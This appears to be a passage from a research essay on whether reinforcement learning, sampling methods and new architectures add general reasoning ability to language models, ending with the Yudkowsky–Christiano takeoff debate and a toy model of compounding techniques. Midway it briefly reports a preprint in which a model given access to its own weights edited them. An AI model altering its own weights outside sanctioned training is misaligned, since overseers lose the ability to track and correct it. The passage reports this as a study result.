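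A stricter version of pass@*k* counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies that also assess the reasoning have been more favourable to reinforcement learning. This is plausible, since the correct answers that a base model reaches only after many attempts are the most likely to be guesses. But *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model can write a chain of reasoning that is easy to check yet has no influence on its final answer. Scoring the chain would then measure how well the model explains answers rather than how well it finds them.

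The objection makes the AIME curves hard to trust at several hundred attempts. It does not explain away the programming results.

### Longer training and outside help

Yue and colleagues' longest run may also have been a poor test of long training. From step 150 to step 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, so the model was increasingly learning those 2,000 problems. ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, trained for much longer. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the extra steps expanded what the models could solve, but that after thousands of steps progress stalled and performance sometimes began to fall. If NVIDIA's summary of its own work is right, Yue and colleagues' result applies to training of ordinary length and does not show a fixed limit on reinforcement learning.

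*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning could take a model beyond its base abilities by improving simple sub-tasks, which the model can then combine into solutions it didn't have before. Suppose a hard problem needs eight steps, and the base model gets each one right 40% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1,500 attempts, too rarely to learn much from it directly. But it will solve problems that need only two of those steps 16% of the time, so training on them can work. If this raises accuracy on each step to 90%, the model will solve the hard problem 43% of the time. Whether that counts as a new ability or an improvement to an old one depends partly on definition.

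Cai and colleagues tried to push models past the limit. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it could barely solve or could not solve at all. A teacher model then supplied worked solutions to 20 problems near that boundary. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times.

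Cai and colleagues' method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models, across five models and three mathematics tests, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This result doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because some of the new reasoning came from a teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed above its base model at every *k* they tested.

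Using a teacher model doesn't undermine the add-on claim, because an existing network can learn a technique from another model's worked solutions, although the best available model has no better model to copy.

### Better sampling from the same weights

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's better solutions more likely, changing how the software picks tokens might do the same without training. The usual way to favour likely tokens is to lower the temperature setting, which exaggerates the differences between their probabilities. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) instead exaggerates the differences between the probabilities of whole solutions.

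For example, suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The first opening leads to a single solution, which has a probability of 40%. The second leads to three solutions, each with a probability of 20%, so ordinary sampling chooses it 60% of the time. If low-temperature sampling squares the probabilities of the openings, it favours the second even more, because the weights become 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36. Squaring the probabilities of whole solutions favours the first opening instead, because its weight is 0.16 and the second's is 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. This method is therefore less likely to choose openings that are probable overall but lead only to solutions that are each improbable.

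In their experiments, Karan and Du raised the probabilities to the fourth power. Nobody can list every possible solution, so their software approximates the result. The model writes a stretch of text, the software picks a random point in it, and the model rewrites everything after that point. The software then keeps one of the versions, favoring the more likely one. This method, which they call power sampling, uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. They compared it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

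| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| | Programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| | Science | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| | Programming | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| | Science | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
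| Phi-3.5-mini | Mathematics | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| | Programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| | Science | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on mathematics for both Qwen models. But comparing either method with ordinary sampling makes it look better than it is. Lowering the temperature alone, which takes no extra computation, gave the Qwen models more than half of the improvement in mathematics that reinforcement learning did.

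The result also depends on the difficulty of the problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base with 120 AIME problems, where reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling did no better than always taking the most likely token. On one set of AIME problems, it also raised the share of attempts that reached no answer from 12% to 22%. Apparently, a base model's most confident solutions are good on fairly easy problems but much less reliable on hard ones.

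### A few borrowed decisions

Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the solutions, but whenever its first choice for the next token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, a gain 90% as large as the one from reinforcement learning. Solutions also became nearly twice as long, because each replacement changed what the base model wrote afterwards.

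The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and just forcing the base model to start with this word recovered 35% of the improvement. Simple rules for other words did not help. One that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of position cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%, although the trained model uses the word often. It evidently matters where a model checks its work, which may be why forcing "Wait" had such mixed results in earlier experiments.

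Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, reached a similar conclusion by changing a base model's internal activity instead of its words. They recorded a reasoning model's internal activity as it wrote, and used a small network to sort its sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they found a pattern they could add to the base model's activity to make that step more likely. The base model then wrote the solutions. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activity determined which pattern to add.

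For four models trained only by reinforcement learning, this method recovered about 76% of the gap between the base model and the trained one, although the researchers intervened on only about 5 to 12% of tokens. When they chose the kind of step at random, recovery fell to between 20 and 28% in the two models they checked. For models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the full method recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while fine-tuning on another model's solutions can add new ones. This agrees with what Yue and colleagues found using a completely different method.

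However, recovery varied widely between tasks around the 76% average. For the two larger models, it was around 90% on school arithmetic but only 49 to 60% on competition mathematics. The rest of the gap could be new ability, or the added patterns could be too crude for hard problems.

Both experiments also needed the trained model to run throughout. The base model could write 96% of a good solution but lacked the judgement to choose the other 4%, without which it might never have reached the answer. That judgement is a large part of what people mean by skill in mathematics, so "drawing out" understates the change.

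Zhang and colleagues' 2026 tests confirmed the crossing curves. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model 61.4%. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%, clearly more than the trained model, though the mixture's lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's choices therefore seem more useful than its pass@256 score alone would indicate. The researchers add that this doesn't show that reinforcement learning created new solution paths, since no finite number of attempts can reveal every path a model has.

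Later work has narrowed the dispute. Ordinary reinforcement learning mainly helps a model choose better among things it can already do, while training on other models' solutions can teach it to do new things. It is still unclear whether much longer training can do so without a teacher model.

### Does training on mathematics help with anything else?

A technique contributes to generality only if it transfers. In Karan and Du's experiments, one Qwen model solved 32.9% of programming problems without extra training, 51.2% when simply sampled at a low temperature, and 53.7% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Compared with low-temperature sampling, the mathematics training helped that model solve 4 more programming problems out of 164, and helped a second Qwen model solve 6 more. In science, the gains were 9 and 10 questions out of 198. These differences all favor training, but they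 are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

The Phi model did much worse, with its programming score falling from 21.3% to 13.4% after training on mathematics. One task was to write a line of code that kept only the strings starting with a given prefix, but the model's code checked for the prefix repeated twice. Its mathematics score hardly rose, so this was probably a bad training run rather than a typical effect of learning mathematics. The result still shows that a model can lose skills its developers aren't testing.

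Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions carries a similar risk. Cai and colleagues note that it can make a model forget earlier knowledge and skills if developers don't control the mix of training examples. This was one reason they used so few examples. The method that seems best at adding new reasoning may therefore need the most care if the aim is a more general model.

Yue and colleagues' training run shows that improvement can be narrow even within mathematics. The first 150 steps improved accuracy on new problems about as much as on the training problems. But the last 300 steps raised accuracy by 16 points on the training problems, 3 points on new problems from the same collection and 2 points on a different mathematics test. Similarly, the student who practised digit span transferred little of that improvement to consonants.

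On this evidence, a model that learns to solve problems with checkable answers also applies some better habits in related subjects, but it does not become much better at everything. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's poor scores at following instructions fit this.

### When is reliability a new ability?

Under pass@*k*, a model gets credit for a correct answer even if nobody could pick it out from the wrong ones. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts can be useful to a programmer with good tests, but not to a patient asking for medical advice, to whom the 999 wrong answers will look much like the right one. We normally count reliability as part of a person's ability, so a student who gets a quadratic equation right once in fifty tries has not learned to solve quadratics.

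A base model's rare successes are also useful to developers because reinforcement learning can make them common. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes using pass@*k* with many attempts to judge base models on hard problems, because some models can solve difficult tasks but seldom do.

Reliability matters most over long tasks. Suppose a job takes 50 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about once in 70,000 attempts. At 98% per step, it finishes on 36% of attempts. Training of this kind teaches the model nothing new about any single step, since it could usually do each one already, but it lets the model often finish a job that it could almost never finish before. Checking each step before going on would help the weaker model too, but many jobs can't be checked reliably until the end.

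So a technique could greatly widen the range of tasks a model can complete while only drawing out abilities it already had. But a task may include steps that the base model almost never gets right, and making the other steps more reliable won't help with those.

The clearest evidence that training added an ability would be that the trained model regularly solves a kind of problem that the base model fails at even under generous conditions. The test would have to use new problems, give both models the same length limit and good prompts and sampling, and score answers in a way that guesses can't pass. The training would also have to exclude solutions from a stronger model, because otherwise the result would show only that abilities can be copied.

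Even if the base model failed every attempt, its success rate might not be zero. After 1,024 failures, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. But if the trained model solved the same problem in half of its attempts, training would have multiplied the success rate by more than 150, which would be hard to describe as drawing out an existing ability. To count as a gain in generality, the improvement would also have to appear on kinds of problems that the training never included.

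## What has required a new architecture?

The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, brought the largest known gain from changing the architecture of language models. Before then, the strongest language models were mostly recurrent networks, usually long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. No prompt, practice or harness can turn a trained LSTM into a transformer, so this change was brainware by the working test.

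### From LSTMs to transformers

An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries what it has read in a memory of fixed size. At token *t* it updates each number *c* in that memory by the rule

*cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ*

Here *g* is new information, *f* controls how much of the old memory the network keeps, and *i* controls how much of the new information it adds. If *f* stays at 0.99, about 37% of an item remains after 100 tokens and less than 1% after 500. The network can learn to hold important items for longer, but everything it remembers must share the same limited space.

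A transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier position. To use the record, position *i* computes a list of numbers called a query, *qᵢ*, and compares it with a similar list called a key, *kⱼ*, at each position *j* up to its own. The share of attention that goes to position *j* is

*aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)*

where *d* is the length of the lists and the sum covers all the positions that *i* can see. The layer then adds up the information at those positions in these proportions. A word 500 tokens back is as easy to reach as the previous one.

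Attention also suits modern chips. The whole text is available during training, so a transformer layer can work on every position at once, while an LSTM has to finish token 499 before it starts token 500. The tradeoff is that a transformer can do only a fixed number of sequential steps per token, a limit that models later got around by writing out intermediate steps.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most modern components reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than two. All the improvements together,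 including the transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. At this scale, the improvements accounted for very little of the estimated 22,000-fold reduction.

They found much of it by training networks of different sizes. Part of a model's prediction error is unavoidable, and the rest falls as a power of training compute *C*. If that power is *a* for LSTMs and *b* for transformers, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain is proportional to

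*C^(1 − a/b)*

Gundlach and colleagues found that *b* was larger than *a*, so the gain grows with compute. If the two were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale. On their figures, the gain grows by about 63% a year while the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold, so the gain slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Reverting four of the transformer's components to early versions barely changed its slope.

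Extended to 2023 budgets, their results give this breakdown:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between network size and amount of training text | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The move to transformers accounts for 72% of the total efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. It was equivalent to about four years of growth in compute budgets. The estimate also implies that efficiency can rise rapidly each year without a steady supply of inventions, since one old invention can become more valuable as developers spend more.

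### How secure is that estimate?

The figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, the LSTMs in the experiment each used less than 10¹⁷ calculations, about 100,000 times less than the 2023 budgets. A small error in either slope would become a large error over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the slopes by 25% in both directions, the two largest items still made up most of the total. They also acknowledge that few people have worked on how best to scale an LSTM, so a better-tuned one might have done better.

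*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 figure, attributes much less progress to the transformer. It fits a statistical model to published results and puts the gain at 7.2, with a plausible range from 3.3 to 45.7. That would be about a fifth of algorithmic progress over nine years. But the paper compares transformers with a mixture of other designs, some newer than the LSTM, and gives one number for all scales. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, a single number will be too low for the largest models.

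Newer recurrent networks also cast some doubt on whether the replacement had to be a transformer. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers like Meta's Llama 2 with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process a text in parallel during training. Across 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion weights, xLSTM predicted text better for the same compute. Its memory takes less compute to run than attention, so the same amount of compute can support a larger network. Some of xLSTM's inventors ran the comparison, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so others need to repeat it with a newer transformer. If the result holds up, language models needed something better than the LSTM of 2012, but attention was only one way to get it.

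Another objection is that data deserves much of the credit usually given to algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author combined each year's model designs from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections. At their largest budget, newer text was worth a factor of 12.0, and newer model designs and training settings were worth only 3.7. They scored the models on fairly easy questions and suspect that careful filtering of text matters less for large models.

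These results are more consistent than they first appear. The 2019 design was GPT-2, already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be the most important change. Both studies found that later changes added little efficiency. Patel and his co-author also think that efficiency understates what design work achieved. Training runs tend to break down as networks grow, and many changes to the transformer mainly prevented this. A change that makes a run ten times larger possible may show no gain in a small experiment.

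### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

People can easily credit an architecture with a gain that came from something else. In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient published *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, which describes a network of 27 million weights with two modules loosely modelled on the brain. A slow module plans and a fast one works out details. After training on about 1,000 examples, the network scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must find the rule behind two or three pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. DeepSeek-R1, about 25,000 times as large, scored 15.8%. The paper presents the design as a viable alternative to chains of thought.

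ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed that the result was real, with a score of 32% on puzzles that are not available online. The researchers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer scored within about five points of the original model, although nobody had tuned it and it used less compute.

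Most of the gain came from a loop around the network. The model produces an answer, then feeds its internal state back in and tries to improve the answer, up to 16 times. During training, it receives a correction after every attempt. Allowing one round of improvement instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it. The loop mattered most in training. A model trained with 16 rounds but allowed only one attempt at test time still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained without refinement.

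Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, took the simplification further. Her Tiny Recursive Model has one network of two layers and about 7 million weights. It holds a current answer and a set of working numbers, updates the working numbers six times, and then updates the answer. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 40.3% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and 87.4% instead of 55.0% on very hard Sudoku puzzles. Together, the two sets of experiments separate the effects of several choices:

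| Change | Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two brain-inspired modules instead of an ordinary network | ARC-AGI-1 | 35.7% | 39.0% |
| Training on repeated improvements instead of one attempt | ARC-AGI-1 | 19% | 39% |
| Training on a whole cycle of updates instead of the last step | Sudoku | 56.5% | 87.4% |
| One shared network instead of two | Sudoku | 82.4% | 87.4% |
| Two layers, used more often, instead of four | Sudoku | 79.5% | 87.4% |
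| A simpler way of mixing positions instead of attention | Sudoku | 74.7% | 87.4% |
| The same replacement for attention | Mazes | 85.3% | 0% |

The first two rows are for the older model and the rest are for the newer one. The brain-inspired part added about three points, and the repeated improvement added about twenty. The last two rows show that architecture can still matter a great deal, since removing attention helped with a small Sudoku grid but made the model useless on large mazes.

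Repeated improvement is hard to classify as either an add-on or a new architecture. These networks learned with the loop from the start, so nobody added it to an existing network. But the loop does not depend on a special network, and developers can put a similar one around a finished language model. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists Grok-4, a language model from xAI, at 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 by itself and 79.6% inside a custom-built system. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the custom system raised its score from 16.0% to 29.4%.

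The small models also lack generality. They learn a separate label for every puzzle and don't see the example grids when they answer, so they can't attempt a puzzle that was missing from their training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that accuracy falls to zero without the right label, and that voting across 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle adds nearly 11 points to the score. When ARC Prize trained the Hierarchical Reasoning Model only on the example grids of the 400 test puzzles, it still scored 31%. Most of its skill therefore came from training on each puzzle's own examples rather than from other puzzles.

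### Learning from experience

People who think language models need a new design most often point to continual learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills after training. A deployed model can keep new information only as notes stored outside its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading from a separate database. Developers could keep training the weights, but training on a new task tends to overwrite the weights that older skills depend on, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

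The most ambitious recent proposal is HOPE, which Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) developed at Google and describe in *Nested Learning*. They point out that when a transformer is in use, its record of the current text changes with every token but its weights never change. HOPE fills the range between these two kinds of memory with blocks that update at different rates. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon forget, while slow ones keep knowledge longer and can help restore some of what the fast ones lose. Part of the network also learns the rule by which it changes itself.

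Behrouz and colleagues tested HOPE on learning a new language, adding new categories to ones it already knew, and answering questions about unfamiliar documents. They call the results promising and the design a proof of concept. Success on a short series of tasks is encouraging, but an assistant would face the much harder test of absorbing thousands of unrelated experiences without losing its earlier skills.

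The rival approach leaves the model unchanged and improves the notes it works from. Most of the field now takes this approach, according to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026). *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares it to aviation, where engineers succeeded without copying flapping wings. Long contexts, good retrieval and a capable model might likewise be enough for any practical purpose.

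Saved notes seem to be enough for knowledge that fits into sentences. A model can note that a client wants invoices in euros without changing its weights. Notes seem less adequate for skills. A mechanic who can hear that an engine is about to fail could write pages about the sound without making a beginner any good at recognising it. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also summarises some evidence from earlier work on grid puzzles, in which temporarily updating a language model's weights on a puzzle's examples worked better than putting the examples in its context.

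That result favours learning in the weights but not a new architecture, because the language models kept their existing one. A November 2026 preprint, described in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), goes further. Researchers gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to some graded practice problems, and switched off its training tools. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, the model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions, three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment independently. Every session also started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another.

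Future systems may combine the two approaches. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues for models that adapt quickly through their context and also learn by updating their weights. People do something similar when they follow written instructions for a few weeks until they no longer need them.

### Long memory

Attention lets a model search a text easily, but longer texts take much more computation because the model compares every token with all the tokens before it. Doubling a text from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens raises the number of comparisons in each attention head from about 32 million to about 128 million.

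A recurrent network such as xLSTM avoids this because its memory stays the same size however long the text becomes. In experiments by Beck and colleagues, the best transformer size for a given compute budget shrank as texts got longer, because attention used more of the compute, while the best xLSTM size hardly changed. But like older LSTMs, xLSTM must eventually discard some information to stay within its fixed memory, and it has to select what to keep before it receives the question.

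The rival approach is to store notes in the harness. Summaries lose details too, but a harness can also keep the full original on disk for the model to search again, which a fixed-size memory does not allow. For work that leaves written records, the case for a new architecture is therefore mostly about cost.

### Learning from fewer examples

DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much language as a child hears by the early teens, which is about 100 million words. The comparison is rough because a child also sees, touches and acts, but no plausible correction removes most of the difference.

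In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data during training. He thinks developers have mostly made the data broader and better. The finding that newer text improved models more than newer designs did supports this view, at least for small models.

The Tiny Recursive Model has the most striking result of the new designs discussed here. It learned from 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and solved 87.4% of about 423,000 new ones, while a 27-million-weight network that directly output its answers solved none. But training also used 1,000 reshuffled versions of each puzzle. The programmers knew which changes keep a Sudoku valid, such as swapping all the 3s and 7s, and this knowledge substituted for a great many examples. Nobody has an equally reliable way to create valid variations of a legal contract or a conversation.

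Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that looping a tiny network works well because the network has too few weights to memorise a small set of examples, though she says she has no theory to support this. If she is right, the method may help least with tasks that require knowing many facts, where language models are strongest, because a model needs enough weights to store those facts.

The alternative is to train on a large amount of data once. Afterward, a language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its context, and Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 worked solutions to train one to reason at length. A company that wants a model to fill in a new form may not care how much data the original training took. The need for data remains a serious problem in subjects where few examples exist anywhere, such as a new scientific instrument or a language with a few hundred speakers.

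### Reasoning without written steps

Some general language models are now looped networks, which rerun their layers instead of writing out reasoning steps. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues trained two such models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The larger has 2.6 billion weights and uses its layers up to four times per token. Zhu and colleagues report that the models match ordinary ones with up to 12 billion weights on many tests.

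This is probably the best evidence that reasoning of this kind can work in a general language model, although looping saves less computation than the small number of weights suggests. Running 2.6 billion weights four times takes about as much computation as running 10.4 billion once. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about the small puzzle solvers, where reusing layers reduces the number of weights much more than the amount of sequential computation. Looping still saves memory, and no reasoning step has to fit into a single token.

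Written steps have some practical advantages over looping. A developer can add them to any capable model, a person can read them, and they can include calls to tools. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on the hard Sudoku puzzles when it had to work them out in text, but many language models can write an ordinary program that solves such puzzles in moments. Looping would be most valuable for problems that take many steps and are hard to put into either words or code, which might include judging how a pile of irregular stones will settle.

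### What frontier designs have changed

The architectures of the leading closed models are secret, so the clearest evidence comes from companies that publish their weights. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. The newer model uses different versions of attention and of the method for marking positions. It is also a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer contains many small subnetworks and sends each token through only a few. If software had improved tenfold a year, as the Epoch AI author tentatively estimates, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. The author doubts that such modest design changes could explain this, and suggests other causes, namely better data and older inventions that help more at larger scale.

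Open models from 2026 have kept the mixture of experts and changed attention further. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion weights for each token. It also adopts a method from DeepSeek that picks out the earlier tokens most likely to matter and attends only to those. In the largest of Alibaba's first Qwen3.5 models, three of every four layers replace ordinary attention with a recurrent memory of fixed size, while the fourth can still attend to every earlier token. This design brings back recurrence, which the transformer had displaced, to reduce the computation needed for long texts.

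These are real changes of architecture, and a developer has to build them in through extensive training. They mostly reduce the computing resources needed for abilities that transformers already had. This can still matter a great deal to techniques, because a 50,000-token chain of thought or a large file of notes is only useful if the model can process it with the resources available. Some apparent progress in techniques has therefore depended on changes to the underlying architecture.

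### Do language models need replacing?

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that models trained to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sets out his alternative. Much of what people and animals know about the world comes from watching and acting, and never appears in writing. LeCun wants a system to learn a model of how the world changes, predict the results of possible actions, and compare those results to choose a plan. It should predict abstract features, because predicting how every leaf on a tree will move is impossible and unnecessary.

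V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, tests part of this idea. It learned from over a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan the movements of a robot arm in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects on roughly 65 to 80% of attempts. This is good evidence that prediction from video can support planning, though the range of tasks was very small. V-JEPA 2 is also built from transformer layers, and it differs from language models mainly in what it predicts and what data it learns from. So even if LeCun is right that predicting text is not enough, the transformer might not need to be replaced.

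He has also argued that a model that writes one token at a time will go wrong in long answers, because each token adds another chance of an error it can't recover from. This argument now looks weak, since R1-Zero's answers became more accurate as they grew longer.

Other critics have focused on how models learn. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs his own company, regards 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observes that companies are paying for training environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be a waste of money if developers were close to a system that learned as people do, because such a system could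 pick up these skills on the job.

The best reply is that a system can handle unfamiliar problems without learning as people do. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of games it had never seen, within its context and without any change to its weights. That is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only repeat skills their developers built into them. It is weaker evidence about architecture, because Astra's is secret. R1-Zero's architecture is public, but that model improved mostly in mathematics and code.

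Patel's argument is also weaker than it first seems. A company might pay to teach a model Excel in advance even if the model could learn it at work, because it can then copy the skill to every customer at once. Employers train new staff for much the same reason. But his point about learning on the job is still strong. A new employee is usually much better at the work after six months, including in ways that nobody has written down. The model that edited its own weights came closest to improving itself in this way, but it started each session without anything it had learned in earlier ones.

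## How quickly could techniques improve general intelligence?

Humans underwent the fastest known rise in general intelligence. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about seven million years ago and kept much the same brain parts, yet humans invented farming, writing and nuclear power within the last 12,000 years. Some people expect a similar jump in AI, where a system with a slightly better design than its predecessors is vastly more powerful.

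In September 2021, Yudkowsky commented on "Takeoff Speeds", an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology but less than 10% of our effect on the world. Natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, so he inferred that a small improvement in design must be able to make a mind far more general.

The same comments contain his clearest statement of the add-on idea. He wrote that brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could scale up to building a nuclear plant, with "some added cognitive tech that didn't require new brainware". Such techniques could appear quickly because they didn't require genetic change. This is closer to the fourth premise of the add-on argument than his other remarks from that year, but still falls short, because in his account techniques made people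 powerful only after evolution had made them general. He was claiming that techniques can spread very fast among minds ready to use them.

### Does the human jump tell us about AI?

Christiano objects that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture, so a simple change that would have made them much better at these could go unused for millions of years. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should find such changes early and improve on them gradually. Similarly, a carmaker that has never worked on fuel efficiency might halve its cars' consumption in a year, but after decades of work, a 2% cut in a year would be a good result.

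Yudkowsky replied that although evolution optimized for something different, that doesn't change what it produced. If a few changes to an ape produced a mind as general as ours, then such designs exist, and AI developers could come across one too. He seems right that this is possible, but his argument doesn't show how many useful, less general designs developers would reach first. Language models are already one. They are much more general than earlier programs but less general than people, and they are in wide commercial use.

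In an earlier essay, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo found Christiano's objection plausible but far from convincing. He gave only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. For example, much of the field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised simple versions of them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Developers also choose only a network's general outline and let training fill in the details, which makes it easier to miss something important.

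Chain-of-thought prompting is a good test of this, because it needed no new weights. A few hobbyists noticed the benefit soon after GPT-3's release in 2020, but the technique became widely known only in 2022. Researchers did overlook a simple and powerful change, as Ngo feared, but only for about two years.

By 2021 Ngo had a different objection to the evolutionary argument. He thought that culture had caused much of the human jump, and that AI systems couldn't gain as much by discovering culture later because they learn from it from the start. In an earlier essay, he explained why culture might have taken off abruptly. If learners copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it lasts for about 10 rounds of copying, and at 95% it lasts for about 20. A small improvement in copying can therefore double the time a group has to build on each skill.

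Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that culture suddenly let people keep knowledge that had previously died with each generation. He says AI training has no comparable loss to fix, because developers can already copy a model's weights and reuse its training data.

Yudkowsky agreed that some causes of the human jump would be missing from AI, but said AI would have new ones. Human brains can't grow a hundredfold or join together, whereas developers can run more copies of an AI and connect them. He also expected AI to have thresholds of its own, even if nobody could name them in advance. Ngo answered that people would do whatever an AI couldn't yet do, which would make its effects more gradual. He added that it was hard to make a trained network benefit from more computation while it was running.

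That last point was reasonable in 2021 but no longer holds. Models now use extra computation by writing longer chains of thought or making many attempts, so techniques have removed one of the obstacles to Yudkowsky's scenario. Pope and Ngo's point about culture has held up better, but it has a gap, because a deployed model usually can't pass what it learns during use to its successors, except in notes or through later training. If developers remove this limit, AI systems could have something like a cultural jump after all.

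### A model of compounding techniques

How quickly techniques improve general intelligence depends on how much each one helps and how long the next takes to find. Suppose an AI research system starts with an ability of 1, where ability measures how fast it can do the thinking part of research. In one case, every new technique multiplies ability by 5. In the other, the multipliers shrink as 5, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, with the amount above 1 halving each time.

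| Techniques found | Ability, with constant multipliers | Ability, with shrinking multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 15 |
| 3 | 125 | 30 |
| 4 | 625 | 45 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 56 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 71 |

The shrinking case has a ceiling. The multipliers after the fifth are 1 + 1/8, 1 + 1/16, 1 + 1/32 and so on, and the fractions add up to 1/4. Since 1 + *x* is always less than *eˣ* for positive *x*, all the remaining techniques together multiply ability by less than

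*e^(1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + …) = e^(1/4) ≈ 1.28*

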